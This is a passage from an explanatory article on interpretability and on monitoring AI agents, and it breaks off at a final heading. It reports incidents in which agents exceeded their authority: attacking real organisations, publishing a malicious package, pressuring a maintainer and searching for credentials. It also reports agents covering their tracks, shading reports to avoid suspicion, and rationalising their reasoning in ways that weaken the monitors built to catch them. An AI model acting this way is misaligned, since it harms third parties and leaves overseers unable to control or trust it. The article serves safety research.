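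If OpenAI applied its corrected method to Astra, as it had to earlier models' system cards, the sandbagging artefact is unlikely to explain the fall. The company also says Astra is better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 internal programming tasks. Both findings can be true, but the fall weakens the evidence that Astra is better aligned. If the flagging software relied on reasoning text, and that text now reveals less, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because the software missed more of its misbehaviour. A monitor that caught 80% of one model's violations and 40% of another's would raise half as many flags for the second even if both misbehaved equally often.

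The same problem affects counts of how often models write about being tested. On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to emphasise that its measurements covered only the reasoning about grading and monitoring that the model had put into words. Researchers would have to look for unspoken reasoning in the model's activations.

METR's argument suggests that the trend could continue because reasoning text is most informative when a model can't do the task without it, and a more capable model can do more without it. A change in model design could also make reasoning text less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, in which the model passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can compute more before writing each word. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra's reasoning than about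 other companies taking the technique further.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers train reasoning models to write at length before acting, and that this text can become part of the computation because training favours whatever writing leads to a rewarded result. A written plan that the model needs is hard to fake without spoiling the result.

### Reasons written before a tool call

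Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from opening files as an agent, but several experiments have tested whether agents act on the reasons they write. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used poker, where software can calculate a sensible move for comparison. He asked separately whether the agent's decision follows from its reasoning and whether its action follows from its decision.

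The second link, from the stated decision to the action, was very reliable. When agents had to state their decision on a separate line before acting, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead extracted the decision from ordinary sentences, the apparent mismatch rose to 22–26% for the Claude and Gemini models. The software had often picked out a move that the agent mentioned and then rejected. An AI analyst reading thousands of transcripts could make similar mistakes.

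The first link was weaker. In a second experiment, agents had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they would need to make staying in worthwhile, and a rule for choosing between folding, calling and raising. In one hand, the agent put its chance of winning at 42% and the chance it needed at 16.7%. By its own rule it should have raised, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

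Haiku misapplied a correctly stated rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and all but one of these errors were on the cautious side. If the model were just bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, which suggests that a preference for caution was overriding the calculation. In DeepSeek-Reasoner, misapplied rules made up 8% of the errors Wang could classify, compared with a third for Haiku.

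In the payroll run, the agent wrote that the remaining file might hold current rates, then opened it. Wang's results suggest that an announced step like this is a good guide to the agent's next call, but they give less support for believing that the stated reason is why the agent made the call. *Mind the GAP* also looks for a more worrying mismatch, in which the agent names a risk in its reasoning and makes the forbidden call anyway, as many of the Hugging Face agents did. Its search relies on set phrases, so it misses risks that an agent describes in other words.

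Researchers can test whether a written reason has any effect by removing it. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this in a scenario where a model acting as an agent can resort to blackmail. Some of the models' reasoning mentioned self-preservation, a natural explanation for blackmail. The researchers deleted the sentences that mentioned it and had the model continue from that point, repeating this if the idea came back. The idea usually disappeared for good after one to four rounds.

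Removing it made almost no difference to the decision. The study measures the change as a divergence between two probability distributions, where 0 means no change, and reports values of about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail had been a 50-50 choice, that would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. The study concludes that these sentences work more like rationalisations than causes. This is strong evidence about the sentences but weaker evidence about the motive, because the threat to the model was still in its context and could have influenced the model without the model writing about it. A simpler version of the measure gave every kind of sentence similar importance, so it couldn't identify what drove the decision.

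In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) instead changed the decision and looked at what happened to the reasons. They shifted a small model's activations towards making a tool call. In one test, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. With its activations shifted, it wrote that the request was about playing music, not adjusting the volume, but then treated the volume tool as the way to play the song and set the volume to 100. The transcript contained a poor but complete reason for the call and no trace of the researchers' intervention.

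### Asking the agent afterwards

The buyer in the payroll example could simply ask the agent why it opened the spreadsheet. The agent would probably give a sensible answer, but that answer is a new output from a new context. The model chose its action at step 5 from the context $c_5$. Its explanation $e$ comes from the history of the whole run, $h_T$, together with the buyer's question $q$:

$$a_5 \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid c_5), \qquad e \sim \pi_\theta(e \mid h_T, q).$$

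By then the context shows that the spreadsheet held salaries and that the price was somewhere else. The question suggests that something went wrong. The model can work out a plausible reason from all this, as a colleague reading the transcript could. Developers also train models to give answers that look helpful and harmless, and this training can influence how a model explains a mistake. If the buyer asks in a fresh conversation, the model doesn't have the transcript and can only guess.

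The separation isn't always complete. If the software keeps the earlier context word for word, the model recomputes the same activations for that part or reuses stored ones, and its answer could in principle draw on them. The model can't do this for any part that the software has shortened or left out, which often includes the reasoning.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) compared what models wrote while answering with what they said when asked later. It used seven types of hint and 770 test cases. With sycophancy hints, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning 43.6% of the time but confirmed seeing it 89.1% of the time when asked. With metadata hints, the figures were 40.0% and 90.9%.

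A follow-up question can therefore bring out information that the reasoning omitted. But a model can easily answer "Did you see the hint?" by looking back at the prompt, so a yes doesn't establish that it noticed the hint when it first answered, let alone that it acted on it. The models followed sycophancy hints in 45.5% of cases, about half as often as they confirmed seeing them, so an operator who treated every yes as an admission of influence would be wrong in many cases.

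Introspection would require the model to report something about its own processing that an outsider couldn't get from the text. One test would be to give the same transcript to a different model and compare the two explanations. If the second model identifies the true cause just as often, the test gives no evidence that the first has special access to its own reasons. Researchers would have to know the true cause, for example by planting it as in the hint experiments. The confirmation rates above can't show introspection, because any model could find the hint in the prompt.

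There is still a case for involving the model. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose treating it as a partner in a long conversation, in which it works out what the user already understands and explains what they are missing. They contrast this "agentic interpretability" with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internal parts. They compare the model's role to that of a good teacher, who notices where a student is confused. They hope people could learn things from such conversations that no human yet knows, such as new ideas in chess.

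The proposal depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead the user and that conversation may miss important behaviour, so they consider inspective methods better suited to high-stakes safety work. The proposal is also hard to evaluate, because the person's replies shape the explanation and every conversation is different. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model to end with a written summary that other people can check.

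For models that might deceive, they suggest combining the two approaches by questioning the model while researchers alter its internal state. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers can see. In the "Baby Shark" result, the altered model gave a fluent reason that had nothing to do with the alteration, but the researchers could recognise it as a rationalisation because they had caused the change.

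After an incident, an agent's explanation is most useful as a list of things to check. If the payroll agent says it opened the spreadsheet because it couldn't read the invoice, the firm can supply a readable invoice, rerun the agent repeatedly from step 5, and count how often it still opens the spreadsheet.

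## Reading a tool call from the model's activations

A model computes activations for its whole context before it writes the first word of a reply, so the activations may contain information that its written reasons leave out, such as whether the payroll agent registered that a folder was off limits. Three studies from May 2026 tried to read simpler facts about tool calls from activations. They could often predict whether a model needed a tool, but they did not show that the model acted on that information.

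### How a probe works

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, asked whether a model's activations indicate that it needs a tool for a task. They built a linear probe in four steps:

1. They gave the model a task and saved its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply.
2. They made the model attempt the same task without tools. If it failed, they labelled the task 1 (tool needed), and if it succeeded, 0.
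3. They fitted the probe to the activations and labels of 900 tasks.
4. They tested the probe on 2,250 other tasks.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Write $\mathbf{h}$ for the list of activations, in bold to distinguish it from the history $h_t$ of a run. Then

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

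Fitting the probe means choosing its weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for tasks labelled 1 and close to 0 for the rest. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and fitting gave $\mathbf{w} = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. A new task with activations (1.0, 0.4) then gets the sum $2 \times 1.0 - 0.4 - 1 = 0.6$, which $\sigma$ converts to a probability of 0.65. Here are six test tasks:

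| Activations | Sum | Probability | Tool needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 | yes |
| (1.0, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.65 | yes |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.55 | no |
| (0.6, 0.9) | −0.7 | 0.33 | yes |
| (0.3, 0.8) | −1.2 | 0.23 | no |
| (0.1, 1.2) | −2.0 | 0.12 | no |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies four of the six tasks correctly. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off. To calculate it, we pair every task that needs a tool with every task that doesn't, and find the fraction of pairs in which the probe gives the task that needs a tool the higher probability. Here that is eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

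Real probes use far more numbers. Sun and colleagues used between 59,392 and 663,552 activations per task, depending on the model. With only 900 tasks, a linear probe that large can usually fit any labels, even random ones. A good score on the training tasks is therefore not evidence that the probe works, and researchers have to penalise large weights and test on new tasks.

### What the probes could predict

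Sun and colleagues tested six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. The tasks ranged from calculating 235 × 48 and naming the capital of France to arithmetic with numbers in the trillions and questions about invented entities, which no model could have learned about. Their probes reached AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96.

The models often acted differently from what the probes would predict. Llama-3.3-70B could solve 75% of the easy tasks without tools, but with tools it made 1,482 calls on 750 of these tasks. Written reasoning didn't fix this. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.93, but when the researchers told the model to consider first whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote about calling tools without producing a valid call.

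Sun and colleagues then used the probe to guide the model. Depending on the probability, they started the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. Averaged over the six models, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. An instruction to use tools sparingly reduced calls almost as much but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The probe's effect on accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2.

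In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), of the bank Barclays, studied longer agent runs from a dataset published by Nvidia. They used two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained one probe to predict whether the next step required a tool call, and another to predict whether the call was low, medium or high risk. They took the label for whether a tool was needed from the next step in the dataset, so it did not depend on what either model could do without a tool.

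Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, studied dependencies between tool calls. For example, a customer-service agent might look up a user, receive an ID number and put that number into a request for the user's orders, so the second call depends on the first. They ran such an agent on Qwen3-32B and collected 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 runs. They labelled a pair dependent if at least four consecutive characters from the earlier call's result reappeared in the later call's arguments. Their probe used the activations at the end of both calls.

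| Prediction | Study | Score | Score without activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model need a tool? | Sun and colleagues | AUC 0.89–0.96 | 0.5 (chance) |
| Should the next step be a tool call? | Tatsat and Shater | 75% and 71% correct | 52% and 51% (always "yes") |
| How risky is the call? | Tatsat and Shater | 90% and 89% correct | 89% and 87% (always "low") |
| Did the later call use the earlier call's result? | Sun and Kazakov | AUC 0.87 | 0.79 (order of the calls) |

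The risk probe had high accuracy, but almost nine in ten calls were low risk, so a rule that always answered "low" would be nearly as accurate without catching any high-risk calls. A better measure of the probe's value is how many high-risk calls it caught, which was 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma.

Sun and Kazakov compared their probe with more alternatives than the other two studies did. When they shuffled the labels and retrained the probe 500 times, its AUC never exceeded 0.57. They also trained a classifier without activations, using only the order of the calls, the tools' names and the overlap in text. Its AUC was 0.83, only about 0.04 below the probe's. An investigator with the full transcript doesn't need the probe, because they could search for repeated text, which is how Sun and Kazakov made the labels. The result is more useful as evidence that the model represents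 how its calls are connected.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe's weights don't tell a reader what the probe has picked up on, because a single activation usually contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It consists of an encoder, which computes the features $\mathbf{z}$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activations from them:

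$$\mathbf{z} = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\phi$ sets most values to zero. Researchers train the matrices so that $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ stays close to $\mathbf{h}$ while few features are active.

For example, an SAE with three features might have the directions (0.8, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1). If the activations are (1.6, 1.2), multiplying them by each direction, number by number, and adding the results gives 2.0, 0 and −1.2. If $\phi$ sets negative values to zero, only the first feature remains active. The decoder multiplies that feature's direction by 2.0 and recovers (1.6, 1.2). Both activations are nonzero, but one feature is enough to describe them. Real SAEs are much larger. One for GPT-OSS has more than 100,000 features.

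Features start out as numbered, unnamed directions. To label one, Tatsat and Shater collected the passages on which it was most active and had a language model summarise what they had in common, which produced labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". They treat the labels as aids to interpretation rather than definitive names. That caution is reasonable because a label based on the strongest examples may not fit the many passages where the feature is only weakly active.

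Tatsat and Shater trained the probes in the table on these features. Probes trained directly on the activations were more accurate on whether a tool was needed, at 82% and 81% compared with 75% and 71% for the feature-based probes. They accept the lower accuracy because a reviewer can see which features contributed to a warning.

How much the reviewer learns depends on the features. The strongest ones for tool need included "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which would fit many of a bank's documents. For risk, the five example features for Gemma all concern passwords or accounts. Only one of the five for GPT-OSS does, and another is labeled "motivation / overcoming challenges". An auditor who received that label with a warning would learn little about why the call was risky.

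### Labels, topics and intentions

A probe learns to predict its labels, which may differ from what an investigator wants to know. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk levels by matching keywords in the tools' names and functions. Searching and reading count as low risk, creating a file as medium, and logging in or sending a message as high. A tool called "run-code" is medium risk, but one called "python_exec" is high. When the payroll agent opened the spreadsheet, it only read a file. The problem was whose file it was, but even a perfect probe trained on these labels would have classified the action as low risk.

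Sun and Kazakov's labels would also miss part of what happened in the payroll case. The agent got the spreadsheet's name from an earlier result, so a probe could connect those two calls. But the unreadable invoice may be why the agent kept looking, and nothing from the invoice reappears in the later call. Sun and Kazakov acknowledge that their definition excludes calls that an earlier result prompted without supplying any of their text.

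Even when the labels are right, a probe can respond to the topic of a tool call instead of the agent's intent. The high-risk group in the Nvidia data includes tools for changing passwords and registering users, so a feature for passwords helps predict the label whatever the agent intends. That feature could be just as active when an employee asks for help with a forgotten password as when an agent is about to use a stolen one.

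One of Tatsat and Shater's own examples suggests that the risk probe may respond to a call's subject, such as trading or accounts, instead of what the call would do. They applied the probe without retraining to a second benchmark, where it agreed with the labels on fewer than half of the calls. In one run about trading shares, the probe rated all five steps high risk, but only placing the order was labeled high risk. Looking up the account's details was labeled low risk, yet the probe gave it an 84% probability of being high risk.

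The claim that models "already know" when they need a tool is open to a similar doubt. A probe could detect signs that a task is hard, such as long numbers and unfamiliar names, even if the model hadn't assessed its own ability. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. They used each probe to guide Qwen3-4B's tool calls, and compared the results at cut-offs that led to about the same number of calls. Accuracy was 84.8% with the original probe and 82.2% with the second. They conclude that labels specific to the model help, but don't claim to have ruled out surface signs of difficulty.

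None of the three studies ran the test needed to separate topic from intention. That test would use pairs of contexts on the same subject, with the agent having permission in one but not the other. A probe for "out of scope" should give different outputs for the two contexts, even though both mention the same passwords. Researchers would also have to rule out that the probe was only detecting the wording of the permission.

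### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's next action, and Tatsat and Shater's results hint at this. When they replayed runs with GPT-OSS, the model skipped 34% of the tool calls it should have made. The probe flagged about three quarters of these skipped calls, which is about the same share as it flagged among all steps that needed a tool. If the probe had been detecting the model's decision, it should have flagged a smaller share of the skipped calls. More likely, it was detecting something about the situation.

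Testing whether information affects an agent's behavior requires changing the information and watching the agent. Tatsat and Shater set selected features to zero and reran the probe. For GPT-OSS, removing the ten strongest features reversed the probe's answer in four of ten cases, while removing random features did almost nothing. But they never returned the altered activations to the model, so the test shows only what the probe relies on. Sun and Kazakov describe the test as showing an effect on the agent's choice of tool, but Tatsat and Shater explicitly leave that claim to future work.

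Sun and colleagues changed their models' behavior by adding a written sentence to the start of the reply. A model that continues from "I need to use a tool for this question" is responding to those words, regardless of what its activations contained before. The experiment shows that the probe is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the model would have used the signal it reads without the added sentence.

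Sun and Kazakov came closest to testing whether the model uses the information the probe reads to choose its next call. In 80 pairs of cases that differed in one dependency, they replaced activations from one case with those from the other and let the model continue. The probe's reading at a later point shifted slightly, so the change had spread through the model, but the agent's next call did not change in any of the pairs. The model may not use this information, or it may have recovered what it needed from other activations or from the text still in its context.

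Other experiments have changed what a model does, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did in the "Baby Shark" test. Sun and Kazakov report that two other studies from 2026 steered which tool a model chose. An investigator would want to show that a probe can detect "out of scope" from a direction in activation space, and that the agent stops more often when researchers strengthen that same direction.

| Possible flaw | Test | Results in the three studies |
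|---|---|---|
| The probe could have fitted any labels | shuffle the labels and retrain | Sun and Kazakov: the score fell to chance |
| The text alone gives the answer | train a classifier without activations | Sun and Kazakov: activations added about 0.04 to the AUC |
| The probe works only on familiar tasks | apply it elsewhere without retraining | Sun and colleagues: AUC 0.67–0.80; Tatsat and Shater: 88% and 78% agreement on need, 47% and 44% on risk |
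| The probe follows the topic | vary the permission but not the topic | not run |
| The model doesn't use the information | change the activations and watch the action | Sun and Kazakov: the next call did not change |

### The UK test runs

In August 2026 the Barclays researchers' work became part of a proposal for monitoring agents in business. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, prompted the proposal. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August.

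AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

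AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a closed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The 10 runs were therefore not independent, and their share of the 122 is a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

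AISI explains the actions as attempts to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

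The agent's conduct doesn't show whether it took the maintainer for a real person or a character in the exercise. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which it might have done in either case. A model's apparent belief can also change during a run. Help Net Security reports that in a separate test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then reasoned its way back to treating the situation as a simulation.

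The proposal that followed would add activation monitoring to the checks firms already run on an agent's text and tool calls. Before each call, probes would estimate whether the agent needs the tool and how risky the call is, and software would then allow the call, send it for review or block it. The proposal claims only that signs of risk may be present in activations before they show in an action. It does not claim that the probes would have flagged the AISI incident or that they could fully explain an agent's decisions.

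The published scores support that narrower claim, but a firm would have to handle many alerts. In Tatsat and Shater's test, the GPT-OSS probe rated 69 of 987 calls high risk, 20 of them wrongly. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls would trigger about 14 alerts in one run. A hacking exercise would trigger many more, because it consists mostly of running commands, which their scheme classes as high risk. The same command may be permitted against a practice target but forbidden against a real one, so a useful probe would have to detect which kind of target the agent represents itself as acting on.

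Simpler measures might have stopped these agents earlier. The agents' messages and code changes were visible in their tool calls, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time, and its staff learned of the problem from unusual network traffic. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, neither of which requires reading the model's activations.

Activations might be more useful for the question AISI could not answer, which is whether the agent believed the exercise was real. Researchers could record activations in exercises and in real settings, and train a probe to tell the two apart. At first, the probe would only detect differences between the settings, not which setting the model believes it is in. A stronger test would be to shift the activations towards "real" in a safe copy of the exercise and see whether the agent then leaves the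 maintainer alone.

### Who can read activations

A firm can apply these methods to models with published weights, such as GPT-OSS, Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Running a probe adds almost no computation because the model produces the activations anyway. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it added less than a millisecond per task. Features are harder to obtain because someone must first train an SAE for that model. Tatsat and Shater used SAEs that others had published.

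Only the developer, or someone it has given access, can apply a probe to a closed model such as Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has found features in its Claude models, but its customers can't check which features were active when an agent opened a file.

A firm that holds the model's weights can recompute the activations for a step, apart from small numerical differences, by running the step's exact context through the same version of the model. It therefore doesn't have to store the activations, but its logs have to include the full text of the messages, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

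## Claude's internal states during rule-breaking actions

Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so what the public knows about their activations during an incident comes from the company itself. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) examines the model's activations during several programming sessions in which it broke a rule or did more than its user had asked. In September the company applied similar methods to agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, and it withdrew a July claim about what those agents believed.

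### Turning activations into words

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, which gives its researchers labelled features like those Tatsat and Shater used. Each label is a word or short phrase. To get full sentences, Anthropic trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to summarize the content of the activations at a single token. It calls this tool an activation verbalizer.

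The verbalizer is a language model, and Anthropic warns that it may invent details of the context. Anthropic gives weight to a concept only when the output mentions it consistently, especially at several tokens. Checking for repetition helps against random errors but not systematic ones. If the verbalizer has learned that people who delete files often worry about the consequences, it might mention worry at every token near a deletion.

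By September Anthropic was using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn the activations into a paragraph of text instead of a list of features. It also used a simpler tool, the template lens. To look for the word "perhaps", for example, researchers average the activations from every point in a large body of text where "perhaps" comes next. They can then measure how closely the activations at any point in an agent's run resemble that average, even if the agent writes a different word.

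### A search for credentials

In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system and running programs for credentials, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program that supervised it.

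A feature for security risks and data leaks activated when the model first inspected a running program and grew stronger during the memory search. A feature for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model proposed reading the supervisor's memory. The verbalizer's output included the words "longshot" and "risky". Anthropic concludes that the model had some awareness that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but finds no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. Features for persisting after failure and for changing approach were also active. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to do what the user wanted outweighed its assessment of the risk.

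Researchers then strengthened or weakened the model's feature for unsafe code and sampled new continuations of the session. When they strengthened it, the model searched for credentials less often, usually because it called the task unsafe and declined to go on. When they weakened it, the model also searched less often, because it didn't consider looking in running programs and tried ordinary means instead. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature encodes both the idea of a risky action and a negative connotation, so a little of it can bring the action to mind and a lot can trigger a refusal.

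The same feature was active during the misbehaviour, and altering it changed the misbehaviour. None of the three studies of tool calls showed both. However, any large disturbance of the activations might interrupt a long search. Anthropic controlled for this with random directions in its experiments on whether the model recognises tests, but it describes no such control for the credential search. The result also complicates monitoring, because a strong reading could come just before either a forbidden action or a refusal.

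Anthropic ran a broader steering experiment on destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. It cut real transcripts off just before the action and let the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while steering towards frustration, paranoia or perfectionism made them less likely. Steering towards these negative states also led the model to write more reasoning before acting, which seems to be why it took fewer destructive actions. In sessions without steering, activations before a destructive action were also stronger in the positive directions and weaker in the negative ones, though none of these results require the model to feel calm or frustrated.

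### Covering up

Two other sessions involved concealment. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit certain files and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It called the idea "sneaky" in its own text. It made the code remove itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. That technical reason is plausible, but features for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the clean-up, and the verbalizer's output at that point was "cleanup to avoid detection".

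In the second session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked figure without saying where it came from. It also widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing that the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active when the model widened the margin.

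In the second case, the reasoning text already shows what the model was doing, and the activations mostly confirm it. The activations add more in the first case, where the model's stated reason was innocent. Anthropic reports no steering test for either case, so we can't tell whether the features for concealment helped cause the clean-up or the wider margin. Both sessions came from earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says it has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version.

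The features and the verbalizer sometimes suggest different explanations. In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a setting that would have switched off permission checks. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbalizer's output included "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic proposes that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, even though the model considered that act legitimate. If so, an active "policy violation" feature doesn't show that the model thought it was doing wrong.

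The absence of an active feature is even harder to interpret. In the case of the leaked answer, no concerning features were active when the model wrote the broad search, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the search was an accident. In another session, the model deleted a test file that was blocking it, and the verbalizer repeatedly produced phrases about being graded, though no feature for grading was active. Anthropic suspects that its autoencoder was too small to have learned that feature. The same limitation could explain why no concerning features were active during the broad search. The transcript is better evidence of an accident, because it shows that the model was working on an unrelated problem.

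### Tracing a circuit

Features and verbal summaries indicate what a model represented at some point, but not how one representation led to the next. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to trace those steps for a single output. They replace parts of the model with a substitute made of features, calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, and discard the weak links. They then check the resulting diagram by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model. For example, when researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

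Anthropic reported in 2025 that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. Even short prompts could take hours to analyse. The substitute reproduces the model only in part, and the early diagrams did not show why the model attended to one word instead of another. Anthropic began to address the attention problem in later work that year.

For Mythos Preview, researchers sometimes used a cheaper calculation. They measured how much an output $y$ would change with a small change in each feature, which helps to separate features that matter from features that are merely active. A common version of this calculation gives feature $i$ the score

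$$\text{attribution}_i = z_i \,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activation. Suppose a feature for passwords has an activation of 6.0, but each unit of it adds only 0.05 to the score for a certain tool call. It contributes 0.3. A feature for persistence at 2.0 that adds 0.5 per unit contributes 1.0, although it is only a third as active. The formula treats the model as if it responded in a straight line, so researchers still need steering to confirm the result.

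Neither calculation explains a whole session. The credential search involved many tool calls, and each call depended on the result of the previous one. Anthropic published the active features and a steering test for that session, but no traced circuit.

### Did the models think the targets were simulated?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each case, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. It was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake by Anthropic and its contractor Irregular had left access open. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope.

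Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems after losing contact with its assigned target.

In July Anthropic said the models had mostly assumed that the systems they found were part of the exercise, and it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It based its account of the models' beliefs on their reasoning text and published nothing from their activations. However, its June system card for Mythos 5 had reported interpretability analyses showing that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. That finding came from other tasks, but it was a reason to be cautious about relying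 on a model's reasoning text.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) withdrew the strong claim about Claude's beliefs. The company wrote that it should not have based the claim solely on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it has studied less closely.

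| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reasoning text said about the targets | simulated, with brief doubts | simulated, until it recognised a real company | real, but part of the exercise |
| Evidence the model called real during the run | 1% | 31% | not measured |
| The same evidence, judged separately | 79% real | 66% real | not measured |
| Evidence from activations | weak signs of unspoken doubt | weak signs of rationalisation | none reported |

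For the comparison in the middle rows, researchers showed each tool result to a fresh copy of the same model without the rest of the transcript. For the internal model, they used only the stretch when it was debating whether the internet it had reached was real. The fresh copies recognised far more of the evidence as real, so the models were able to interpret it. Something in the run's context, which included the false statement about internet access, had changed how the original copies read it.

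Early on, Mythos 5 came close to concluding, correctly, that it was on the real internet. After 81 actions it wrote that one sign "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, but never tested this systematically.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model said they might in up to about 88% of answers. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%. It dropped to almost zero after the agent's software first shortened the context, then rose to about 40% after the second time. Because the model's stated beliefs depend on how software has summarised the conversation, they are a poor guide to why it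 acted hundreds of steps earlier. When researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise.

To test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, researchers returned to the point just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its intended environment in about 45% of cases with or without the signs. When researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped pursuing its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. Weakening the belief seems to have changed the model's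 behavior only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The three models' behaviour has different explanations. Opus 4.7 did not think its target was a simulation. When asked during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that the model had authorisation. The internal research model used about 50,000 tokens considering whether its target was real and reached the wrong conclusion. It later stopped when it recognised a real company's name, which Anthropic described in July as an encouraging sign. But when researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so the original outcome was probably luck.

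### What the activations added

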